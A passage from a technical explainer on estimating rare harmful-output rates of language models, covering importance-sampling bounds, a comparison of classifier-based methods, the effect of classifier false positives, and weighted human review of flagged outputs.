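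The estimate of Z is unbiased, but its logarithm is too low on average. For example, estimates of 0.5 and 1.5 in 10,000 average to the correct value of 1 in 10,000, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 0.87 in 10,000. The average logarithm is therefore a lower bound on log Z. An upper bound requires at least one exact sample from the target distribution. With a yes/no classifier, researchers can get one by sampling from the original model until the classifier flags an output, but this takes about a million attempts if the classifier flags 1 output in a million. If the two bounds are close together, the estimate of Z is accurate.

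The methods differ in what they require of a classifier:

| Method | Quantity estimated | Assumption about the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | How often the judge flags the original model's outputs | The judge's label is the definition of harm |
| Liu, Didier and colleagues | How often a score passes a threshold | The score and threshold define the event |
| Wu and Hilton | How often a chosen token ranks first | None, because a program can check the token exactly |
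| Jones and colleagues | The highest risk among many future prompts | A yes/no test identifies the behaviour correctly |
| Zhao and colleagues | The average of φ over the original model's outputs | φ expresses the intended target |

None of these sampling methods corrects a classifier's mistakes. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, and a classifier detects 90% of real cases but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 other outputs, fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. Even a perfect sampling method would then estimate the rate at about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times too high. Showing that the false positive rate is below 1 in 100,000 by labelling random outputs would take about 300,000 labels with no false positives.

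Having people check the flagged outputs while keeping the sampling weights takes much less work. In the importance sampling example, the 200 flagged outputs gave an estimated rate of 2 in 10,000. If people confirm outputs that carry 40% of the flagged outputs' total weight, the estimate falls to 0.8 in 10,000. The calculation uses the share of weight rather than the share of outputs because one heavily weighted false alarm can distort the estimate more than dozens of light ones. The estimate still omits harmful outputs that the classifier missed, so people should also label some unflagged outputs, starting with those that have the largest weights.
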